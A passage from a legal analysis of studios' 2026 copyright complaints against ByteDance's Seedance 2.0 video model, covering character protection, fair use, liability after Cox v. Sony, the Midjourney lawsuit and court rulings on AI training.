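The examples best support the complaint about outputs, because anyone can compare a clip of Darth Vader with *Star Wars* without access to ByteDance's computers or training data. The main gap is proof of where each clip came from. The MPA drew at least partly on social media, and its lawyers wrote carefully of "videos publicly attributed to Seedance". Sony likewise referred to outputs "reportedly generated by the model". A person posting a clip can name the wrong model or edit the clip first. For a lawsuit, the studios would do better to run the model themselves and record each prompt, upload and result.

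Piracy Monitor's *ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 AI video generator is a ‘high-speed piracy engine’* (2026) reports that studios had found reproductions of scenes, costumes "and even full episodes" of series. Seedance makes at most 15 seconds of video at a time, so a 20-minute episode would take at least 80 clips, which someone would have to select and join. If such episodes exist, users did much more to make them than to make a single clip from a short prompt.

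The examples are much weaker evidence that ByteDance trained Seedance on studio films, because famous characters can also end up in a model's videos through trailers, fan footage or users' uploads. No Film School argued that Seedance could only imitate *Breaking Bad* and Spider-Man if ByteDance had fed it several episodes and films, and Paramount's "self-evident" claim rests on similar reasoning. ByteDance may well have used studio films, but the clips that the studios cited don't prove it, and ByteDance could settle the question by disclosing its training data.

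One of Netflix's best examples supports its complaint about outputs but gives little support to its complaint about training. LeMoine pointed to videos that reproduced the "Lady in Silver" gown worn by Sophie Baek, a character in the fourth season of *Bridgerton*. A particular costume is a much better sign of copying than a general resemblance to period drama. But Netflix released the season's first episodes on 29 January 2026, only nine days before testers began using Seedance 2.0. ByteDance is unlikely to have collected the episodes, trained the model on them and released it in that time. The model could have learned the gown from earlier publicity, but a user probably uploaded an image of it. The example may therefore help ByteDance's argument that users were responsible.

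For the same reason, the MPA overstated its case when it called training on members' works "a necessary first step" towards infringing output. A clip made from an uploaded picture might infringe even if the model had not been trained on works featuring the character.

The complaint about guardrails is partly about how strong they were. On 12 February, Rivkin objected to a lack of "meaningful" safeguards, which left open the possibility that ByteDance had some. Eight days later, the MPA wrote that ByteDance had released the service without any guardrails. ByteDance spoke of strengthening its "current safeguards", so it evidently claimed to have some. The number of famous characters that appeared on social media suggests that any safeguards did little to protect the studios' works.

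Sony argued that the infringement was wilful, and cited the missing guardrails as evidence. They matter mainly as evidence of ByteDance's state of mind, because a lack of guardrails is not a separate kind of copyright infringement. ByteDance could reply that an inadequate filter shows carelessness, not a decision to infringe. That reply would be less convincing for anything that happened after 13 February, because by then Disney had told ByteDance's top lawyer which characters were appearing.

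### ByteDance's answer and the lawsuit that did not come

ByteDance did not publicly answer the MPA by 27 February. It may have answered privately, since the two sides later said they had begun talking soon after the letter. In March, two US senators dismissed its promise of stronger safeguards as "a delay tactic", according to *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* from Senator Blackburn's office. By then, ByteDance had reportedly shelved the model's worldwide launch, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*.

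Netflix did not carry out its threat of immediate litigation, and no studio appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance by early December 2026. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk, in *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026), found no notable lawsuit as of 6 March. Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to Seedance, counted "zero lawsuits" about five months after the launch. It has a commercial interest in making the model look safe, but a studio's lawsuit would be hard to hide. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) traced the two sides' August agreement to the MPA's February letter, not to a court case.

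Some secondary accounts nevertheless claim that Disney sued. They probably confuse its letter to ByteDance with its lawsuits against Midjourney and MiniMax, which press reports often mentioned alongside the letter.

ByteDance does face an American lawsuit over a different video model. Ted Entertainment, which runs YouTube channels, accuses the company of wrongly scraping (automatically collecting) YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo, which makes videos from text and images. In early October 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that ByteDance must face the suit, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). The ruling does not decide whether ByteDance broke the law.

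## Do clips of famous characters infringe US copyright, and who is liable for them?

A Seedance clip of Darth Vader or Spider-Man probably infringes US copyright, even in a scene that no studio filmed, unless its maker has a licence or a good fair use defence. American courts have long protected famous characters. ByteDance's liability is less certain because the courts have yet to settle who makes the copy when a customer types a character's name and a company's model generates the clip. The main pending test is a lawsuit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against the image generator Midjourney.

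### When copyright protects a character

Copyright can protect a character separately from the film it appears in. The usual test comes from *DC Comics v. Towle*, a 2015 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Mark Towle built and sold replicas of the Batmobile and argued that copyright did not protect a car. The court ruled that the Batmobile was a character and that Towle had infringed DC's copyright. Under its test, copyright protects a character that:

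- has physical as well as conceptual qualities
- is recognisable as the same character wherever it appears
- is especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression

Darth Vader easily meets all three conditions. From film to film, he has a black helmet with a grille, a cape, a chest panel and loud mechanical breathing. Disney would keep its protection even if his costume changed slightly. The Batmobile's bodywork changed a good deal over the decades, but the court found it consistent enough because it remained a bat-themed, high-tech car for fighting crime.

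A prompt for "an evil warlord in dark armour who commands a fleet of starships" describes only a stock character, which any film-maker may use. Disney benefited from this limit on copyright in 2020, when the Ninth Circuit rejected Denise Daniels's claim that Disney had copied her Moodsters, five colour-coded characters who each stood for an emotion, in *Inside Out*. The court ruled for Disney partly because nobody can own the idea of colour-coded emotions and partly because the Moodsters' looks and names had changed too much over the years.

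Courts compare the finished video with the character, so the wording of the prompt doesn't decide whether the video infringes. Disney has no claim if Seedance responds to the warlord prompt with a generic warlord, but it does if the model adds Vader's helmet and breathing, even though nobody typed his name. In 1995, MGM won a preliminary injunction against a Honda commercial whose suave hero escaped a villain in a high-speed chase. Honda never called him James Bond, but the judge found him similar enough that the commercial probably infringed.

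Live-action characters in ordinary clothes are harder to protect. Much of what viewers recognise in Walter White is Bryan Cranston's face, which falls under likeness rights rather than copyright. Sony would have to rely on the hat, glasses and goatee, and on how the character talks and behaves. Grogu is much easier for Disney to protect because designers created his whole appearance.

### How similar is similar enough?

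A studio must also show that the clip is substantially similar to its copyrighted work. In the Ninth Circuit, the judge first sets aside anything nobody can own, such as stock scenes and general ideas, and compares the specific elements that remain. If these are similar enough, a jury decides whether an ordinary audience would find the two works substantially similar overall.

Putting a famous character in full costume into a new scene does little to protect a clip's maker from an infringement claim. A video of Darth Vader buying groceries still copies Vader, even though it shares no plot with *Star Wars*. Adding another owner's character doesn't help either. The viral fight between Superman and Thanos copied one character from Warner Bros. and another from Disney, so both studios had grounds to complain.

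Infringement is harder to prove when the resemblance is less obvious. Because AI outputs differ from the original works and from each other, studios will probably have to litigate each alleged infringement separately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025). Doing so for every clip from a popular video generator would be impractical, so studios have good reason to build a case around a few unmistakable characters.

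### Could a fan clip be fair use?

Parody is the most promising defence for many fan clips, but the word has a narrower meaning in copyright law than in conversation. In a 1994 case about the rap group 2 Live Crew's version of "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court explained that a parodist needs to borrow from a work to comment on it. Someone who borrows a work to make fun of something else needs another justification. A clip in which Imperial officers complain to human resources about Vader strangling them is a joke about *Star Wars*, whereas one in which Vader complains about parking fines is mostly a joke about parking that uses him to attract attention.

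This rule has counted against mash-ups. In 2020, the Ninth Circuit rejected a fair use defence for *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, a book that put the crew of *Star Trek* into illustrations closely based on Dr. Seuss's, finding that it did not comment on his work. A clip that simply shows Superman fighting Thanos has much the same problem, because it doesn't comment on either character.

Unofficial sequels and prequels are also risky. Paramount and CBS sued the makers of *Axanar*, a fan-funded *Star Trek* prequel, and in 2017 a federal judge in California ruled that it was not fair use. The two sides settled soon after. The alternate *Game of Thrones* endings that users posted in February would be easier to defend if they mocked the original ending than if they just replaced it.

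Fair use also depends on a clip's effect on the market. Under the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original usually counts against fair use. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* applies this to Midjourney and suggests that a court could find that Midjourney's training is fair use but its outputs still infringe. Disney can also point to a market for licensed clips, since it announced a deal in December 2025 to let OpenAI's users make videos of some of its characters. The law professor Matthew Sag told Fortune (2025) that such deals turn illegal outputs into legal ones, whatever courts decide about training. ByteDance could object that this is circular, because a studio doesn't lose a licence fee if the use was fair and needed no licence. That objection is reasonable for a real parody, but not for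 a clip that people watch simply because they like Spider-Man.

The user and the company may have different fair use defences for the same clip. A fan who makes one video for friends and earns nothing from it has a better case than a company that charges for millions of videos. But if the fan's use is fair, the studio cannot hold the company secondarily liable for it, because secondary liability requires someone else to have infringed. The studio would then need to show that the company infringed directly.

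### Does the user or the company make the copy?

A defendant can directly infringe copyright without knowledge or intent, but courts require the defendant to have meaningfully caused the copying, which lawyers call *volitional conduct*. The owner of a photocopier does not directly infringe just because a customer uses it to copy a novel.

ByteDance could argue that Seedance is like a photocopier, because it makes nothing until someone enters a prompt and then responds automatically. A 2008 decision by the federal appeals court in New York would support this argument. The cable company Cablevision let customers record programmes on its own computers instead of on a box at home, and the court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button.

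The comparison with Cablevision is weaker when the user types only a character's name. Cablevision's customers received the particular programme they had chosen, whereas someone who types "Spider-Man" leaves the design to the model. Robert Rosenberg, an entertainment lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that Midjourney, unlike YouTube, created the work.

In a 2014 dissent about Aereo, a service that streamed broadcast television to subscribers, Justice Antonin Scalia distinguished a copy shop from a video-on-demand service. Both respond automatically to their customers, he wrote, but the video service chooses the content. Seedance resembles both. When a user uploads a picture of Darth Vader and asks the model to animate it, ByteDance looks more like the copy shop. When a user types a character's name, the expression comes from a model that ByteDance built from videos it selected. But ByteDance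 did not assemble a catalogue of Spider-Man clips for users to watch, and it could argue that it chose the training videos but not what users would make. The majority held Aereo directly liable even though subscribers chose what to watch, which suggests that a user's choice does not always protect the service. However, the majority relied heavily on Aereo's resemblance to cable television, so its reasoning may not extend to AI.

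The Ninth Circuit applied the requirement in a 2019 case about the property website Zillow. It largely cleared Zillow over photographs that others had supplied for listings, but not over photographs that Zillow's staff had selected and tagged for a searchable collection. By the same reasoning, a studio's best direct infringement claim against ByteDance is over anything that ByteDance's employees chose to show the public. If ByteDance's official accounts did post *Bridgerton*-style videos, as Netflix alleged, the company itself published them, rather than a customer.

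Copyright owners may also have a claim over how Seedance stores and delivers clips. The service runs on remote computers, so it has to store the finished video and send it to the user, and copyright owners have exclusive rights over distribution and public display as well as copying. Law professor Tyler Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that companies that host files risk direct liability under the Ninth Circuit's "server" test, which focuses on whose computer stores and sends the file. A private delivery to one customer may not count as public, but the argument is stronger when the company shows the clip in a public gallery.

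The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects websites from damages over users' uploads if the sites do not know of specific infringing files, promptly remove any they learn of and meet some further conditions. In the YouTube case that Brooklyn Law School describes, a general awareness that users were uploading pirated clips did not disqualify the site from this protection. TikTok's American joint venture could rely on the same rule when a user posts a Seedance video on TikTok. ByteDance has a weaker claim to protection for generating the video, because the DMCA covers storing material at a user's direction and ByteDance's model produced the material. Lawyers whom Bloomberg Government interviewed disagreed about whether the protection covers AI generators.

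A court could find that both the user and ByteDance infringed directly. Studios would much rather sue ByteDance, which has more money and can change the model.

### What the Supreme Court decided in *Cox v. Sony*

If a court decides that the user made the copy, the studios must rely on secondary liability. The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) was an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, an agent for the music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to share songs illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it ended service for only 32 subscribers over infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

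Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider *induced* infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts, or that it *tailored* the service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Cox won because it had not encouraged anyone to pirate music and people use the internet for many lawful purposes.

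For more than fifty years, lower courts had used a broader rule that made a company liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Motion Picture Association filed a brief in the case but did not formally take either side.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule far too narrow. She wrote that it would let a provider knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website contained only pirated material. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer a company's intent from what it knew. Cox would still have won under that approach because it could not tell which person in a household, hospital or university was downloading songs.

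ByteDance would have more trouble with Sotomayor's test than Cox did, since the operator of a video generator receives every prompt and upload and can link them to an account. Ochoa similarly argues that the majority relied on cases about products, such as the video recorder, whose makers have no contact with buyers after the sale, and overlooked a service's continuing relationship with its users. Lower courts still have to follow the majority opinion.

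Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) also makes a good argument for the majority's rule. It argues that broad secondary liability discourages companies from offering useful services, because they risk paying for what their customers do. Without a limit, an internet provider might disconnect a whole household over one person's downloads. The case for a limit is weaker when the service itself makes the infringing video.

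### What remains of a claim against a video generator

The studios could not easily show that ByteDance tailored Seedance to infringement. People can use it to make advertisements, music videos and original films, and under the 1984 video recorder case a product needs only to be capable of substantial lawful use. Seedance would probably meet that test even if most clips made in its first week had shown famous characters.

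A court might look at one feature instead of the whole service. After *Cox*, the chip company NVIDIA asked a judge to dismiss a claim about its software for building AI models, comparing the software to Cox's internet service. The plaintiffs alleged that the software included scripts for downloading The Pile, a dataset that contained their books. The judge focused on those scripts and let the claim continue, according to *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*, a review by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The ruling concerned only what the plaintiffs had alleged. Still, a studio might have more success against, for example, a ready-made template for superhero fights that reproduced Marvel's characters than against Seedance in general.

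Inducement depends on what the company did to encourage infringement. The classic example is Grokster, a file-sharing company that lost in the Supreme Court in 2005. It had sought out former users of Napster, an earlier piracy service, and earned more from advertising as people shared more files. The Court also held it against Grokster that it had not tried to filter out infringing files, but warned that this would not be enough by itself.

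The MPA complains that ByteDance released Seedance without guardrails. That could support an inducement claim, but the studios would also need evidence that ByteDance encouraged infringement. Netflix's allegation about the #Bridgerton tag is the best example so far. The studios might also cite the technical report in which ByteDance praises the model's accuracy with "well-known IP references", although ByteDance doesn't urge anyone there to use characters without permission. The studios have better evidence of this kind in their case against MiniMax, which they say advertised its video generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket".

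*Cox* also limits the effect of the February letters. If 163,148 notices did not make Cox liable for its customers' infringement, a handful of letters telling ByteDance which characters were appearing would not make it liable for what its own customers do. The letters would matter more if a court found that ByteDance had infringed directly, because they could help show that the infringement was wilful.

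In a case about Eminem's songs on Meta's platforms, one judge treated inducement as a way to prove the intent that contributory infringement requires, not as a separate legal claim, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2026). Since *Cox*, *The New York Times* and other newspapers have dropped their claim that OpenAI materially contributed to its users' infringement, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports. The judge in that case also refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory claims against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for changing their complaints.

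Vicarious liability may now be more useful to the studios, because it does not require intent and the Supreme Court did not consider it in *Cox*. A studio would have to show that ByteDance could control the infringement and profited directly from it. Control should be fairly easy to prove, since ByteDance can refuse prompts, block uploads and close accounts. Better filters make ByteDance look less like Grokster, but they are also evidence of its control. Filters would therefore protect the company best if they left little infringement to sue over.

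The music companies' vicarious liability claim against Cox failed in a lower court on the question of profit. Cox's subscribers paid the same flat monthly fee whether or not they pirated songs. Jimeng, by contrast, charges credits for each video, so a customer who makes ten Spider-Man clips uses more credits than one who makes none. ByteDance could reply that the customer would have spent those credits on other videos. The studios would then need evidence that famous characters attracted customers, and the rush to use Seedance in February might provide some.

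### The case against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025. It was the first lawsuit by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company, according to *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). Warner Bros. filed a similar suit in September, and the court combined the two. Midjourney began with still images and later added video. By one estimate, its revenue reached $300 million in 2024.

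The studios accuse Midjourney of direct and secondary infringement, through both its training and its outputs. Disney and Universal's examples include an image of Chewbacca from the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". Warner's include Batman, Bugs Bunny, and Tom and Jerry. Warner also argues that Midjourney uses its Explore page, which displays subscribers' images, to promote infringement. Midjourney's subscriptions cost from $10 to $120 a month, and customers who pay more can generate more content in less time. This pricing is closer to Jimeng's credits than to Cox's flat fee.

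Midjourney's answer is that the model learns patterns and techniques as an artist would, makes new works and does not reproduce its training material. The company also argues that it cannot police tens of millions of users, who include the studios themselves, and relies on copyright owners to report problems. In its response to Warner, it raised seven defences:

- fair use
- Warner's lack of legal standing to sue over the works
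- a licence to use them
- Warner's own part in creating some of the images
- *unclean hands*, meaning misconduct by Warner itself
- copying too slight to matter
- the DMCA's protection for online services

The point about Warner's own part in creating images matters because studios often test a model themselves before suing. Midjourney asked for every prompt the studios or their lawyers had tried while preparing their complaints, including prompts that failed to produce a famous character. It also wanted documents about the studios' use of AI, arguing that if they used the same technology, they could hardly deny that it produced something new.

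The court granted only part of this request on 15 June 2026. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet explains in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that the studios must hand over certain documents about AI tools intended to make images or videos for consumers, such as approvals to use them with the characters in the case, but not documents about other AI tools. They must also provide the prompts behind the images in their complaints, but can withhold the prompts whose images they did not use, as part of their lawyers' preparation. The court reasoned that these were a tiny number compared with the tens of millions of subscribers' prompts associated with the studios' works, which the two sides were arranging to sample statistically.

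Tushnet objects that the ruling makes it harder to learn how much effort an infringing image took. That effort matters because a character that appears on the first try is different evidence about a model than one that appears on the hundredth. The sample should partly solve this problem, and it may be better evidence because it comes from ordinary customers rather than lawyers looking for infringement. Midjourney asked a judge to reconsider the limits on evidence about the studios' AI use, and both sides had finished their written arguments by late July, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

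That month, Midjourney also used *Cox* to ask for judgment on the contributory claim without a trial, arguing that nothing in the case showed it encouraging users to infringe. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reports that the studios replied in August that they had made many allegations of such encouragement, and that Midjourney's motion did not address vicarious liability. At this stage, a judge normally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would be enough to support the claim. The Explore page could therefore be important, because Warner alleges that Midjourney used images there to attract customers, whereas Cox did not display its customers' pirated songs to attract more.

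The studios have also secured access to Midjourney's training data. On 29 September, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an arrangement, agreed by both sides, that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) adds that a named person must swear that Midjourney left nothing out, and that the studios' lawyers can question that person under oath. Warner's February letter had asked ByteDance only to identify its datasets.

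Midjourney's motion was still pending in mid-October, and the court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December 2026. If the court grants the motion, the studios will lose their contributory claim but can still pursue their direct and vicarious claims. The court has not yet decided whether Midjourney infringed any of their copyrights.

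## Is it lawful to train a video model on films without a licence?

American courts have not settled this question for video models. In June 2025, two trial judges in California ruled that companies had made fair use of books by training chatbots on them, although one of the judges thought such training would usually be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's work. ByteDance would probably find fair use harder to prove than the chatbot companies did, because Seedance generates videos of the studios' characters. Its defence would be weaker still if it had taken the films from pirate sites.

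### Copying at each stage of training

A company cannot train a model on a film without copying it, usually several times. Someone first downloads the film, records a stream or rips a disc, and stores the file. Engineers then cut the film into clips. A two-hour film would make at least 600 clips at the 12-second limit that ByteDance set for Seedance 1.0. Software decodes the clips into frames and resizes them, and an autoencoder compresses the frames into latents, which engineers may save to avoid repeating the work. Computers then load this material many times during training.

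Each stored version can infringe the owner's exclusive right to copy the film, even if nobody watches it. The Copyright Act defines a copy as any object that holds a work stably enough for people to perceive it, directly or with a machine. A latent probably qualifies if a decoder can turn its numbers back into a recognisable scene. It is less certain that data held briefly in a computer's memory qualifies. In the Cablevision case, the court held that a buffer containing about a second of television was too short-lived to count. ByteDance could make the same argument about the last stage of training, but it would still have to justify the stored files.

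The trained model might also count as a copy if it can reproduce scenes closely enough. In that case, a judge could order ByteDance to destroy the model as well as the dataset.

Fair use is the obvious defence to this copying. ByteDance would have to prove it, with evidence about what it copied and why. Even a successful defence might not cover breaking the encryption that discs and streaming services usually have, which the DMCA restricts separately. According to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), Canadian news publishers made a similar claim about protected websites when they sued the AI company Anthropic in October 2026.

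### The two rulings about books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over the books Anthropic had used to train its chatbot, Claude. The company had bought and scanned printed books, but had also downloaded millions from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, and compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write well.

Alsup treated the pirated collection separately and refused to excuse Anthropic for using pirated copies to build a central library, according to Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence 2026 Update* (2026). He objected to how the company had acquired and kept the books, rather than to training on them. Some summaries confuse the two. The entertainment lawyer Jenifer Wallis (2025), for example, writes that Anthropic infringed the pirated books by training on them.

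The authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their books, and Alsup noted that the case would have been different if they had. The studios make that kind of claim about Seedance.

Anthropic settled before trial for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to Mills. At the same rate, a company that had pirated 10,000 films would owe $30 million, which ByteDance could easily afford. At the legal maximum for wilful infringement, it would owe $1.5 billion. The settlement does not bind other courts, but it shows how much the source of the copies can matter.

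Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after *Bartz*. He also ruled for the AI company, but he called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren "inapt" because it played down the market harm from a model that, unlike a pupil, can produce millions of competing books. He described this harm as *market dilution*. If people use a model trained on romance novels to fill online shops with new romances, the original novelists may lose sales even if none of the new books copies theirs.

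Chhabria thought that dilution would often defeat a fair use defence, but Meta won because the authors had barely raised it and had little evidence that it was happening. Wallis quotes Chhabria's explanation that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) summarises Chhabria's view of chatbot training as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's victory to poor lawyering. AI companies can cite the result in *Kadrey*, but much of the reasoning helps copyright owners.

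### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The first federal appeals decision on AI training, issued on 29 September 2026, concerned Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers and has since closed. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The contractor wrote the questions using thousands of *headnotes*, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes, only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns.

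Ross still lost *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, which Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied a competitor's material for "a highly similar purpose", advertised its service against Westlaw at comparable prices and won over some law firms. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI* (2026), the judge accepted that training was an intermediate step but considered the use "minimally transformative at best".

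The court also found that Ross had harmed a market for training licences, although Thomson Reuters did not need to have sold any to prove this. Mills reports that the court described the market as "rapidly developing" and noted that Thomson Reuters was already training its own AI products on the headnotes. Alsup and Chhabria had both rejected this kind of argument as circular in the book cases, and ByteDance could raise the same objection to claims about lost fees for licensed clips.

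Mills goes too far in concluding that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court relied on that market, but also on the direct competition between the two services. Before the ruling, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) identified further differences from the chatbot cases. Ross's system did not generate anything new, and headnotes involve relatively little creativity. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

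The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. A judge in California, where studios tend to sue, could follow it but would not have to. The appeal came partway through the case, so any remaining issues go back to the trial court. Ross can still ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

Critics of the decision have focused on *merger*, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied this rule. There may be only a few accurate ways to summarise a point of law in a sentence or two, but the argument would not help ByteDance, because a superhero story can be filmed in countless ways.

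### How the four factors apply to Seedance

On the first factor, the purpose of the use, ByteDance could argue that it copied films to teach a model how the world looks and moves, and that nobody watched the training copies for entertainment. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, makes a similar argument in support of OpenAI. Its *AI and Copyrights* (2026) describes training as "non-expressive copying for a purely computational purpose". Courts have accepted comparable defences. In 2015, a federal appeals court let Google scan millions of books to build a search index that showed users only short extracts.

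The studios could reply that Google's index helped people find books, whereas Seedance makes more videos. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief against OpenAI that the older technology cases are different and that the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision undermines the rulings OpenAI relies on. *Ross* also helps the studios, because the court considered not just the training but the product it made possible. But a film and a 15-second clip do not compete as closely as two legal search engines. Both judges in the book cases considered training transformative, and a court would probably give that some weight in ByteDance's favour too, though less if the evidence showed that many customers wanted scenes with the studios' characters.

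The second factor, the nature of the work, favours the studios. Films are much more creative than the legal headnotes Ross copied, and Ross still lost. ByteDance's best answer is that a model can learn things from a film that copyright does not protect, such as how rain falls or how a camera follows a car. That is true, but Seedance also learned protected material, such as Spider-Man's costume. Judges usually give this factor little weight.

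The third factor is the amount copied. ByteDance may have copied whole films, although courts sometimes allow complete copying when the purpose requires it, as with Google's index. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the trial judge in *Ross* decided this factor in the start-up's favour because none of the headnotes reached the public. That reasoning would help the developer of a video model that produced only original scenes, but it helps ByteDance less because recognisable characters appear in Seedance's clips. Stronger guardrails could therefore help ByteDance defend its training as well as its outputs.

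The studios could also ask why ByteDance needed their films to train the model. It might have been able to use licensed stock footage or commissioned videos to teach the model how people walk. The company would have to show that this was impractical, or that the resulting model would have been much worse.

Most of the argument would probably concern the fourth factor, harm to the market. ByteDance can argue that nobody will skip a two-hour Spider-Man film because they saw him in a 15-second Seedance clip. But studios sell more than complete films, and short clips can compete with their trailers and advertising. In 2003, the same appeals court that later decided *Ross* ruled against Video Pipeline, which had made its own two-minute previews from Disney films. Those previews could replace Disney's trailers, even though nobody would have watched them instead of the films.

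The claim about lost training licences depends partly on which view of circularity a court accepts. The Copyright Alliance cites agreements between Getty Images and the AI search company Perplexity, between record companies and Stability AI, and between news publishers and both OpenAI and Amazon. These show that AI companies pay for material, but none concerns feature films. A closer example is the 2024 agreement that let the AI company Runway train a model on Lionsgate's film library. Disney's deal with OpenAI is weaker evidence of a training market because it covered the characters users could put in their videos.

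ByteDance would also find it hard to argue that licences were too difficult to arrange. According to Wallis, Meta considered spending $100 million on book licences but gave up when it found no central system for buying them at that scale. Book rights are spread among many authors and publishers, whereas a few studios control many of the best-known films. ByteDance could still object that a video model needs far more footage than Hollywood owns, and that the studios might refuse to sell licences. Chhabria dismissed the idea that paying for works would stop progress, writing that if AI companies need them that badly, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders".

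Market dilution is harder to apply to Hollywood. Chhabria suggested that a flood of AI-written books would probably not hurt Agatha Christie's sales much, but could prevent the next Agatha Christie from finding readers. By the same reasoning, cheap AI video may threaten stock footage companies and little-known animators more than *Star Wars*. CCIA rejects the theory entirely, arguing that copyright exists to promote progress, not to protect established owners from competition. Alsup took much the same view in *Bartz*. A studio that relied on dilution would therefore need a sympathetic judge and figures showing lost sales.

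Courts have often given more weight to evidence of harm than to the general theory. In April 2026, the appeals court that later decided *Ross* found that UpCodes, a website that republished building standards, was probably making fair use of them. The standards' owner had failed to prove that the site was taking its customers, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters had better evidence in *Ross* and won. The studios would need more evidence than viral clips. They could look for advertisers who used Seedance instead of buying a licence, or customers who paid mainly to make videos of famous characters.

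### If ByteDance used pirated films

ByteDance has not disclosed where it got its training videos. Disney's phrase "a pirated library" does not mean Disney had evidence that ByteDance downloaded them from pirate sites.

If ByteDance bought discs, it could cite Alsup's ruling. Wallis thinks Alsup's reasoning could support training on lawfully purchased films, although the company would still have to explain how it got past the discs' encryption. The studios post trailers on YouTube for anyone to watch, but that doesn't give ByteDance permission to store them and train a model on them.

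Pirate sites would be the riskiest source of films legally for ByteDance. The Copyright Alliance argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. A judge who disagreed might still rule as Alsup did, excusing the training but not the collection of pirated copies. File-sharing software creates another problem because it often uploads pieces of a file to other people while downloading it. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* are still pursuing Meta over that kind of distribution. A court could decide that training a model was fair use and still hold the company liable for helping others pirate the same works.

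### The Copyright Office and the MPA

The US Copyright Office concluded in a May 2025 report that some uses of works in AI training may qualify as fair use and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). The Office was most critical of companies that copy huge numbers of works to make commercial products that compete with those works, especially if the companies obtained them illegally. It also accepted that market dilution could count as harm. Seedance is a commercial service that makes entertainment, so it comes fairly close to the kind of use the Office considered hardest to defend.

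Courts do not have to follow the Office, and Alsup rejected market dilution about a month later. Other parts of the government may be more sympathetic to AI companies. Ross cited a Justice Department statement to support its defence, but Thomson Reuters told the court that the statement did not help Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost the appeal soon afterwards.

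The MPA has generally wanted courts to apply existing law to AI. In October 2023, it told the Copyright Office that established copyright principles were adequate and that it saw no need for new legislation. Studios have reason to be cautious, since they use AI tools themselves and sometimes rely on fair use to show other people's work in their films. The MPA was much blunter with ByteDance in February 2026, treating training on its members' works without consent as infringement.

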